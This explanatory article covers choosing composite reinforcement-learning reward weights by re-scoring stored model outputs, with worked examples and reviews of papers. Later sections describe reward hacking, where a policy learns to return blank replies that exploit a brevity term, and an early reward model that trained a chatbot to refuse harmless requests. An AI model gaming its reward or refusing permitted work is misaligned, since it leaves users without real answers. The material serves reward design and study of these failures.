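# Testing a composite reward on stored outputs before reinforcement learning

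## How stored outputs are re-scored under a new reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of example texts. The model writes outputs, and a program or another model gives each one a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers usually use reinforcement learning late in building a chatbot or reasoning model.

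The reward is often a weighted sum of several scores, such as scores for correctness, safety, brevity and use of the user's language. Developers don't know the right weights in advance, and a full training run for every candidate set would cost too much, so they first try the weights on stored outputs. They take a file of prompts and model responses, calculate the reward each response would have received under the new weights, and see which responses score highest. This is static re-scoring, and it requires no training or new outputs. It may not predict what a trained model will do, because training changes which outputs the model produces.

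### How the training works

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and the policy before this training begins is called the starting model. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the training as a loop. The current policy generates a batch of outputs, a reward function scores them, an optimizer updates the policy, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The update depends on each output's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below a baseline. It raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

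The classic recipe also has a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where x is a prompt, y an output and r the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a learned reward is accurate only near the outputs that its makers trained it on. Not everyone keeps it. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, explains that the team dropped the penalty because the policy drifted a long way regardless and the extra copy of the model cost compute.

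*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of three algorithms that recur in this literature, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling from the policy and making several passes of optimization over the sample. Its objective is clipped, so once an update has moved the probability of a choice by more than a set fraction (20 percent in the best-performing setting), moving it further does not increase the objective. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and uses that prediction as its baseline.

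That critic is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it and introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization. GRPO draws a group of outputs to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an output's advantage in this setup depends only on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every reward in the group would leave the advantages unchanged.

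PPO and GRPO keep generating new outputs during training, but direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from stored ones. For each pair of outputs to the same prompt, DPO raises the probability of the one a person preferred relative to the one they rejected, measured against the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues show that this method has the same objective as the formula with the KL penalty.

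### Where composite rewards come from

A reward component is one score for one output. It may come from a rule (for example, checking whether the final number matches the reference answer), from a program that runs the model's code against tests, or from another model. The composite reward is a single number that combines an output's component scores using a set of weights, called the weighting.

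In Mistral's recipe, which is typical, an output in the required format earns 0.1, a correct answer adds 0.9, an output close to the length limit loses up to 0.1, and an output that stays in one language throughout gains 0.1. The team added the language term because the model had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in early experiments. Many components were probably added this way, after someone saw a trained model do something they disliked. A more recent recipe, in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), starts with the share of a prompt's instructions that the answer satisfies, adds 0.3 times a score for writing in the right script, and subtracts 0.3 times a score for repetition. It also has a length coefficient, which is set to zero.

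Changing a weight is easy. In NVIDIA's training library, developers can list the reward functions and their weights in a configuration file, and a ready-made mix defaults to 0.1 for format and 0.9 for accuracy (*nemo_rl.environments.rewards*). Choosing good weights is harder, and published accounts of how people do it are limited. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions in other languages from English evidence, started with equal weights on three components, then lowered the language weight to 0.5 to keep that term from dominating early training. It used the resulting weights in all its experiments. They may well be a good choice, but the heuristic doesn't show whether a language weight of 0.3 or 0.7 would have been better.

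### What each step costs

Generating outputs is usually the slow part of a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which it took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, over 90 percent of the time. They measured lower shares themselves, 49 and 58 percent, and attribute the difference to shorter responses.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on a Cantonese reasoning model, reports that a median training step for its smaller model took 462 seconds, of which generation took 373. In a short first stage of 150 steps, generation took about an hour and computing the rewards took eleven seconds. Reinforcement learning as a whole used 1,697 GPU-hours, excluding failed attempts, compared with 327 for all the project's other training combined. At that rate, comparing ten weightings with a full run for each would take about 17,000 GPU-hours. Re-scoring stored outputs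 would take far less compute because it repeats only the reward computation.

Some kinds of scoring take much more compute, however. A conventional reward model reads the finished output once and gives a score, which is why *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats scoring time as negligible. But many developers now use generative reward models, often called judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring then becomes a full language-model workload that competes with generation and training for the same GPUs. How much compute re-scoring saves therefore depends on what kind of component the developer wants to change.

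### The procedure

1. The developer chooses prompts, preferably from the set that training will use, and several outputs to each. The outputs normally come from the starting model, though logs of earlier training runs can serve too. One output per prompt is too few, because GRPO compares outputs only within a prompt, and a comparison across prompts mostly picks up which prompts are easy.
2. Every component scores every output. The scores go into a table S, with one row per output and one column per component.
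3. For each candidate weighting w, the developer computes R = Sw. Written out for output i, that is $R_i = \sum_k S_{ik} w_k$: each score times its weight, summed along the row.
4. Independently, the developer collects labels of the target quality, meaning what the developer wants from the model, as measured by something outside the reward. Human judgments would do, or tests that the reward does not use.
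5. Within each prompt, the developer compares the order that R gives with the order that the labels give.

Step 3 takes very little compute. Re-scoring a million outputs with five components under a thousand weightings requires five billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop finishes in seconds.

People lose information in step 2 if they save only the total, because they can't recover the component scores from it and must score every output again to change the weights. The total also hides which checks failed. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* gives the example of a model that must look up the weather with exactly one well-formed tool call. Three checks, worth one point each, cover the right call, valid arguments and clean format. A correct call wrapped in stray text can get the same total as a wrong call in perfect format. In the paper's illustrative results, the mean total is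 2.6 out of 3, and only the separate component means (0.8, 1.0 and 0.8) show where points were lost. NVIDIA's design therefore returns the components along with the total.

Composite rewards with a gate need extra care. Under Mistral's scheme, an output in the wrong format gets zero and no further grading. A log of such a run has no correctness scores for those outputs, so it can't be used to test the effect of replacing the gate with a mild format penalty. Running every component on every output when building S, and applying the gate only when combining the scores, avoids this problem.

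In step 4, the target labels have to come from a source other than the automatic checker that supplies the correctness column. If the checker supplies both, putting all the weight on correctness will always look perfect, even on outputs that the checker marks wrongly, and the comparison won't mean much.

### Changing a weight and changing a verifier

Everything in step 3 assumes that the columns of S stay as they are. Suppose the developer wants to reword the instructions to the judge, or accept answers that a strict grader rejected. Then one of the columns is out of date, and the component has to run again on the stored outputs. The same goes for a threshold inside a grader, if the file kept only the pass or fail. (If it kept the underlying number, moving the threshold is arithmetic again, which is a good reason to keep the number.)

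NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Gym can re-score stored rollouts with its "reverify" command, described in NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts*. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, and a verifier is the program that scores it. The command needs two files, which NeMo Gym writes when it first collects the outputs. One holds the rollouts, including the model's responses. The other holds the task details the verifier needs, such as the expected answer or the multiple-choice options, because many verifiers omit these from the records they return. The command matches the two files by task number and attempt number, sends each matched row to the verifier with its new settings, and writes the new rewards to a separate file. The policy does not run again. If the verifier uses a judge model, the judge must run again, but NVIDIA says this still takes far less compute than re-running the policy. That is surely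 true when the outputs contain long reasoning and the judge is brief, but the difference must be smaller when judges reason at length, as in the systems that Zhao and colleagues study.

Besides costing less, reusing the same outputs makes it easier to compare verifiers. If a developer tested the old verifier on one batch of outputs and the new verifier on another, some of the difference in scores would come from chance in the sampling. When rule-based verifiers score the same outputs, any difference comes from the change of verifier. A judge model can give the same text different scores on two runs, so it makes sense to also run the old judge twice and measure how often its scores change.

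By default, the command runs only on verifiers whose declared mode is "stateless", which means that the score depends only on the submitted row and the verifier's settings. Suppose a task requires the model to edit a database, which the verifier then inspects. The file contains the transcript, but the database disappeared when the session ended. The verifier might inspect an empty database and return a score that looks normal. NVIDIA's stated concern is that results like this would be silently wrong. Verifiers of this kind should declare themselves "unsupported". Verifiers that nobody has checked default to "unknown", which the command also rejects. A developer can override the block, in which case the output file's name begins with "unsafe".

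Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can also score a saved log with a new scorer without generating the outputs again. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, it adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, which makes them easier to compare. One example in the document scores the same log with four judge models in turn.

### Four outputs, worked through

In this example, one prompt has four stored outputs, A, B, C and D, and the reward has two components, correctness and brevity. The composite reward is correctness + L × brevity, so L is the only weight to choose. A separate check by hand confirms that only A and B are correct.

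| Output | Correctness | Brevity | Reward at L = 0.5 | Reward at L = 2 | Reward at L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the target quality. Four pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. A–B and C–D do not count because both outputs in each pair have the same label. At L = 0.5 and L = 2, the reward orders all four pairs correctly. At L = 6, the short wrong answer C scores 2.4, above A's 2.2, so accuracy falls to three out of four.

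Algebra gives the weight at which this happens, without a search. A and C tie when 1 + 0.2L = 0.4L, which gives L = 5. In general, a right output ties with a briefer wrong one when L equals the gap in correctness divided by the gap in brevity, and the wrong output ranks higher above that value. B and C therefore tie at L = 1/0.1 = 10. D is less brief than either right answer, so it never overtakes them. Developers sometimes publish such a condition for their own reward. *Mental-R1* (2026), on a model for mental health assessment, combines a format score with an answer score and shows that a correct answer outranks a well-formatted one only if the answer weight is larger than the size of the format penalty.

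The four outputs rank in the same order for every weight L above 0 and below 5, so pairwise accuracy gives no basis for choosing between values such as 0.5, 2 and 4.9.

### Other figures to read off the table

Another useful figure is how often the top-ranked output for each prompt is good according to the labels. This is equivalent to best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n equal to the number of stored outputs per prompt. In the example, B ranks first at all three settings and is correct, so best-of-four shows no fault at L = 6, where pairwise accuracy already does. Past L = 10, C ranks first and best-of-four shows the fault too. The top rank arguably matters more, since training moves probability towards high-reward outputs and ranking errors among the worst ones may do little harm, but reporting both figures takes little extra work.

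If all outputs to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate, and Mistral's team filtered these groups out. A new weighting can change how many there are. For example, a prompt that the model always gets right provides no signal when the reward is correctness alone, but adding any brevity term restores a signal, based only on brevity. Conversely, *Mental-R1* notes that a component with the same value across the whole group cancels out, however large its weight.

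The spread also shows how much each component contributes, which the weights by themselves do not. Correctness varies far more than brevity among these four outputs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and about 0.11. The two happen to be uncorrelated, so the variance of the reward is 0.25 + 0.0125L². At L = 2 brevity supplies a sixth of it. At L = 6 it supplies nearly two thirds. (GRPO goes on to divide by the spread, which has effects of its own.)

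Checking which outputs score above the group's mean can catch a problem that pairwise accuracy misses. At L = 4, both right answers still score higher than both wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But C, a wrong answer, now scores 1.6, and the mean of the four is 1.5. This gives C a positive advantage, so its part of the GRPO update pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The problem starts at about L = 3.3, well before any wrong answer outscores a right one.

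### Why mean rewards do not compare

Average reward is not a valid way to choose between weightings, because it changes with the scale of the reward even when the outputs stay the same. In the bottom row of the table, the mean is 0.5 + 0.25L, so it rises from 0.625 to 2.0 as L goes from 0.5 to 6, while the ordering of the same four outputs gets worse.

A higher mean reward under a new weighting does not show that the outputs are better, even if the reward stays between 0 and 1. If 60 percent of the stored outputs are accurate and 95 percent have the right format, NVIDIA's ready-made mix of accuracy and format gives a mean reward of 0.635 with a format weight of 0.1 and 0.775 with a format weight of 0.5. The outputs are the same in both cases. The mean rises because the second weighting gives more weight to format, and more outputs have the right format than are accurate.

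Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between outputs and have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. For example, adding 100 to every reward raises the mean by 100 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The level of a reward therefore carries no information about where training leads. Differences between outputs to the same prompt do carry some, and orderings and pairwise accuracy depend on those differences. The mean of a single component, or of the target-quality labels, is also safe to compare because its scale stays fixed. The mean rewards of two different models can also be compared under one fixed weighting.

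### How sure the figures are

A pairwise accuracy of 90 percent needs a confidence interval, and treating the pairs as independent makes that interval too narrow. Suppose there are 200 prompts, each with four right and four wrong outputs. That gives 16 right-against-wrong pairs per prompt and 3,200 in all. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about one percentage point either way. But one short wrong answer can lead to several misranked pairs, and a confusing prompt can lead to all 16 being misranked. In the extreme case, where the reward ranks either all or none of a prompt's pairs correctly, there are effectively only 200 observations, and the interval is about four points either way.

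The standard remedy is to resample prompts. The developer draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all the outputs for each one, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results is the 95 percent confidence interval. To compare two weightings, the developer computes both accuracies on each resample and takes the interval of their difference. This interval is usually narrower than one computed from separate resamples, because a hard prompt lowers both accuracies. None of these intervals account for outputs missing from the stored sample.

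Trying a weighting takes very little compute, so people try many of them, and the best of a thousand will score well partly because of luck with these particular prompts. Choosing the weighting on one half of the prompts and measuring it on the other half corrects for this.

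## The case for choosing reward weights on stored outputs

Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so a reward that scores a bad output above a good one will sometimes push the model in the wrong direction. If developers already know which stored outputs are good and which are bad, they can find this error in minutes by re-scoring them, while a training run can take days to reveal it. Choosing weights this way assumes only that a weighting which fails on stored outputs is unlikely to do better on new ones, not that the weighting with the best score on stored outputs will also produce the best model.

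Choosing reward weights on stored outputs can save a lot of time, even in a small project. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart disease. Each run took about 26 hours on one GPU, and grading by a judge model took most of that time. Training once for each of the eight rewards they considered would have taken almost nine days, whereas recalculating all eight from the judge's saved decisions takes only simple arithmetic.

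Re-scoring also avoids most of the noise that reinforcement learning adds, because every weighting scores the same outputs. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that results after reinforcement learning often vary a lot, so they average results over five late checkpoints. Two trained models may therefore differ by chance rather than because of their rewards.

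Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with one good and one bad output. The old weighting scores the good output higher in 900 pairs, and the new one does so in 920. If the weightings had been tested on separate samples of this size, the gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, since its standard error would be about 1.3 points. But when both are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs where they disagree affect the gap. If there are 40 of these and the new weighting is right on 30, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the improvement is probably real for outputs of this kind.

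Some recent papers score a reward offline before training on it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) scores its reward on two public collections of ranked answers, then trains each model for about 800 steps. The two stages don't match exactly, because the offline test used one fixed setting, while in training the team steadily lowered the weight on an overall quality score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly. It splits the labelled questions in half at random 20 times, calibrates every method on the same items from one half, and measures it on the other. It then trains with five different rewards, keeping everything else the same.

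### One pair in the wrong order

Researchers have made similar checks on rewards for self-driving cars. Engineers usually write these rewards by hand, as a sum of terms for things like progress and collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and worked out the full reward for ten of them, mostly by writing to the authors. They then imagined one drive in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another in which it stays parked. They could estimate nine of the rewards for both drives, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

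It is easy to design a reward that mistakenly scores a crash above staying parked. If a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 10 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a 30-kilometre trip earns 5 points, while a parked car earns none. Finding this mistake doesn't require training a policy or running a simulator.

Getting the order right isn't enough, because a policy also takes risks. Knox and colleagues therefore ask how likely success has to be before driving earns more, on average, than staying parked. The break-even probability p solves

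$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the total reward for a drive. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. The order is right, but p comes to 5/6, so driving still earns more than parking if the car crashes on one trip in seven.

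Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply. The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 0.5. These scores rank the three outcomes sensibly, but guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above one third.

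If the crash penalty is heavy, a policy that still drives badly early in training may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value during training. This is reasonable, but it means that the weighting that passes the check may not be the right one to start training with.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't realistically do all of Knox and colleagues' checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It gives the example of checking whether a reward accidentally encourages undesired behaviour. The objection is fair because, although two imagined drives can prove that a reward is faulty, a reward that passes may have other faults that nobody imagined.

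The usual alternative is trial and error, in which designers train a policy, watch what it does, and change the reward until they are satisfied. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that most practitioners still do. This approach has problems too, because the chosen reward may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which takes it outside the conditions they tuned it for.

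Knox and colleagues' comparison gives a pass or a fail. Muslimani and colleagues turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 when a reward reverses a person's ranking to 1 when it reproduces it. Leaving ties aside, the coefficient is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total, so a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent becomes 0.5. In a study of 11 practitioners, participants were 41 percent more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies when they could see the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. The study was small and used one simple test environment, but it suggests that seeing the coefficient helps people choose rewards.

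In some settings, nobody can train a policy and observe how it behaves. *PROF* (2025) deals with learners that have recorded data but no access to the environment. It ranks candidate rewards by how often each one scores expert demonstrations above the other recordings and versions with added noise.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI gave the clearest early account of the practice for language models. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly, without lecturing the user, and to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They added a safety term to the score from an existing reward model trained only on helpfulness.

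To build that term, they wrote the desired behaviour as short statements that are either true or false of a response: it contains an apology, for example, or it criticises the user. A grader, which is also a language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Each response also gets a probability for each of five overall classes, ranging from ideal to containing disallowed content. This makes between 18 and 23 numbers per response, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or refuse with sympathy. The total reward is

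$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, R_help the helpfulness score, φ the grader's numbers and w their weights.

Choosing the weights required responses of known quality. The team took about 6,700 prompts and had a model write four responses to each. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response containing the forbidden content. The behaviour rules determined the correct ranking. For each pair of responses with different ranks, the fitting procedure then calculated a hinge loss:

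$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x, y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. If it leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 3. The procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. Because R includes the helpfulness score, the safety weights have to grow large enough to outweigh that score wherever it is higher for a forbidden answer. Someone setting the weights by hand has to guess how large that is.

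The fit takes a couple of minutes on a standard laptop because there are only about 20 weights to find. Mu and colleagues also found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, so a developer could fit the weights with a much smaller collection.

They then checked the reward on prompts not used in the fit, "even before running RL". They first drew histograms, subtracting the ideal response's reward from the rewards of the other three responses to each prompt because some prompts get higher scores than others. On prompts that called for a firm refusal, the helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden answers. Adding the safety term separated the three groups and ranked them correctly.

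They also calculated an error rate, the share of comparisons in which another response beat the ideal one. With the largest grader, it was 0.3 percent for firm refusals, 0.5 percent for sympathetic ones and 1.5 percent for requests the chatbot should answer. With the smallest grader, the rate for requests it should answer was 33 percent. A developer who saw that number would know not to train with the smallest grader.

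The measured error rates are probably a little too low. The correct ranking came from the same kinds of statement that the reward adds up, and the grader helped to confirm that each synthetic response had the intended traits. If the grader misreads some kind of refusal, the ranking and the reward can both be wrong in the same way. To check the grader, the team labelled 518 responses by hand, and the largest grader got 94 percent of its decisions right.

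Training provided a more independent test. Mu and colleagues ran PPO with the fitted reward and compared the resulting model with two others, one trained only for helpfulness and one also trained with human safety ratings. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table, here slightly below their ordinary average.

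| Trained with | No disallowed content (%) | No needless refusal (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted safety reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |

The lead over human ratings is clear, but the lead over helpfulness alone is only 1.3 points, which is too small to be clear when the two figures have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap between these two models is wider on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, passed 95 percent of the responses from the model with the fitted reward and 86 percent of those from the helpfulness-only model.

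So weights fitted on stored outputs can train a good model. The evidence that they work better than hand-set weights is weaker. The team also trained a medium-sized model with hand-set weights, which ranged from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for one with disallowed content. Its F1 was 93.1, against 94.1 with fitted weights, a difference within the margin of error. But when a request called for a firm refusal, only 3 percent of its responses had the ideal style, compared with 77 percent with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the 3 percent to 68 percent. The original weights were probably too small relative to the helpfulness score to have much effect on style.

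### A failure that stored refusals could have exposed

The model trained on human ratings was the team's second attempt. Their first model refused every evaluation request that it should have answered, but it got a perfect safety score, so a developer who looked only at safety would have rated it highly.

The fault was in the reward model's training data. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt. Their instructions called for a variety of responses but did not specify how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal, which the annotators would have rated low. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts contained these low-rated refusals, and overall, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The reward model apparently learned that refusing is usually fine. The safety ratings made up only about 1 percent of its training data but were enough to ruin the run. To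 fix the data, the team replaced one response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model and the policy.

After running PPO, Mu and colleagues plotted the average reward for helpful answers and for refusals on harmless prompts. The faulty reward model scored the two almost equally. The plot requires stored responses and a reward model but no policy training, so the team could have made it and caught the fault before the first PPO run.

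This is hindsight, since someone would have had to think of including refusals of harmless requests in the test. A random sample of the annotators' data would have contained few of them, for the same reason that the reward model saw few of them. The size of the gap between two answers' scores matters as well as their order. A reward might score the helpful answer slightly higher in most pairs, and so have respectable pairwise accuracy, but train the model only very weakly to produce that answer.

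### What the scores show without labels

Some faults in a reward can be found without labelled outputs. In Ahmadi and colleagues' heart study, each question comes with a list of criteria, such as advising emergency care for possible heart attacks. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward. The team compared eight formulas on the same judge decisions for 6,000 answers.

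A pass/fail formula gave a reward of zero to 99.65 percent of the answers, including one with a rubric score of 0.92 out of 1. Only 21 answers received a non-zero reward. The answers came in 1,000 groups of six, so GRPO could have learned from at most 21 groups. A linear formula, which gives credit for partial success, gave a non-zero reward to 62 percent of the answers.

However, the 6,000 answers came from the policy during 1,000 steps of GRPO training, not from the starting model. The comparison therefore re-scored a training log, and it isn't an example of a team using the test to avoid a bad reward before any training. The pass/fail formula would probably have done at least as badly in the same check on the starting model's answers, since rewards rose during training.

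The team trained with only three of the eight formulas. Hybrid and Complexity-aware, which give partial credit, both raised accuracy on held-out questions from 36 percent to about 50 percent. Neural gave every answer a non-zero reward and had a 0.95 correlation with the rubric score, but the model trained with it was not significantly better than the model before GRPO. The team did not train with the pass/fail formula, so the prediction that it would fail is plausible but untested here. Counting non-zero rewards looks useful for rejecting formulas but not for choosing among the rest.

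Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, go further and set the weights themselves from the spread of stored ratings. They had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people. For each rule k they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\,\log p_k(z)$$

where p(z) is the share of responses that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy turned out to be worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The pattern also held with a smaller rating model and with 20 rules, as Li, Chen and colleagues report in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), a longer version of the paper.

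ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to $e^{-H_k/2}$ and scales the weights to add up to one. A rule with one more unit of entropy than another gets about 61 percent of the other's weight. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a public set of ranked pairs, the resulting reward ordered 88.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5 percent for equal weights and 86.0 percent for weights chosen by a small trained neural network. RewardBench is a collection of stored outputs, so these figures don't measure what a policy would do after training on the reward.

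However, a component can have low entropy without being reliable. In the earlier four-output example, every correctness score was right, but the scores had the highest entropy possible for two values because half the outputs were correct and half were wrong. A component that gave all four outputs a 1 would have zero entropy, and ENCORE's formula would give it about 1.4 times the weight of correctness, even though it would not distinguish between any of the outputs.

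Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge, and a perfectly constant component would not change the ordering anyway. A nearly constant one is riskier because it gets a high weight, so its few exceptions have a large effect even if they are the judge's mistakes. The method seems to work for safety ratings from language models, but there is no strong reason to expect it to work for correctness on hard problems. A developer who can label a few hundred prompts can measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from entropy.

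### Faults that show on almost any sample

Re-scoring stored outputs works best for finding errors in the reward's arithmetic. These errors usually show up whichever outputs the developer has stored, so it matters less that the trained model will write different ones.

A wrong sign is the simplest case. If a developer records repetition as a negative number and then also gives it a negative weight, repetition increases the reward. When the developer re-scores the outputs with that component alone, the most repetitive ones rank highest, and pairwise accuracy will probably fall below the 50 percent expected by chance. A large correctness term can hide this error in the total, so it's worth checking each component separately.

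Mismatched scales are almost as easy to find. A reward model's score might run from −8 to 8 while a format check gives 0 or 1, so equal weights would leave the format check with hardly any influence. Multiplying each component's standard deviation within a prompt by its weight reveals the imbalance. The hand-set weights that produced so few well-styled refusals were probably this kind of mistake, as were driving rewards in which progress outweighed a crash.

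A dead component gives every output the same score, perhaps because a program can't find the answer in the text and returns zero each time, so its column has a standard deviation of zero. A working component gives the same result if the stored outputs don't contain what it is meant to detect. For example, a penalty for threatening language will be zero throughout if no stored response contains a threat. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to add a response that should trigger the penalty, much as Knox and colleagues imagined a crash.

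A saturated score is at the top of its scale for most outputs, so it can't separate good ones from very good ones. If 90 percent of outputs get the top mark, and the marks are independent, all eight outputs to a prompt will tie at the top 43 percent of the time. The real figure will usually be higher, because easy prompts tend to get top marks for all their outputs. A histogram of the stored scores shows the problem. The component needs a finer scale or a stricter grader, because changing the weights won't fix it.

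## The case that only training shows what a reward does

Sign errors and mismatched scales show up on almost any sample, but sceptics of re-scoring worry about faults that show up only on outputs the starting model rarely writes. Re-scoring measures a reward on the starting model's outputs, whereas training searches for the highest-scoring outputs and makes them more probable. A reward can therefore agree with the target quality on every stored output and still train a model to produce something worthless, if the worthless output scores higher than all the stored ones.

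*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a reward-model generalization gap. It is the difference between how well a reward predicts people's preferences on the kind of outputs it was built from and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs. Re-scoring the starting model's outputs measures only the first.

### A reply that nobody sampled

The earlier example had one prompt, four stored outputs and a composite reward of correctness + L × brevity. Suppose the model can also return a blank reply, which is not among the stored outputs. A blank reply is wrong, so its correctness is 0, and no reply can be shorter, so its brevity is 1. Its reward is therefore L.

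At L = 2, the blank reply earns 2.0 and the best stored output, B, earns 1.6, yet pairwise accuracy on the stored outputs is still perfect. The blank reply ties with B when L = 1 + 0.3L, or L ≈ 1.43.

| As L rises | Value of L |
|---|---|
| The blank reply overtakes A | 1.25 |
| The blank reply overtakes B, so it has the highest reward of all | 1.43 |
| C, a wrong stored output, rises above the stored group's mean | 3.33 |
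| C overtakes A, and pairwise accuracy falls below 100 percent | 5 |

For any L between 1.43 and 3.33, the reward passes both checks on the stored outputs, but the policy that maximizes it returns only blanks.

A stored sample can easily miss such a reply. If the starting model returns a blank once in 10,000 outputs, a file with 200 prompts and eight outputs for each has an 85 percent chance of containing none. At the same rate, a training run that generates a million outputs would contain about 100, but training would change the rate. When a blank reply appears in a GRPO group with A, B, C and D at L = 2, its advantage is about 1.3, twice B's. The update therefore pushes the policy towards blanks, and the next batch is likely to contain more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification, meaning that optimization can make an error common that was rare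 in the original model.

A policy might also learn to return blank answers gradually. Even if the starting model never returned one, a five-word wrong answer would outscore a ten-word wrong answer, and a one-word wrong answer would outscore both.

### Why a low average error is no protection

The blank reply barely affects the reward's measured accuracy. If its proper score is 0, the reward at L = 2 is wrong by 2, but with one blank in 10,000 replies this adds only 0.0002 to the average error. Training on this reward could still produce a policy that returns only blanks and is never right, even though a policy that always answers with B would be right every time. Theorists call this shortfall from the best available policy the regret.

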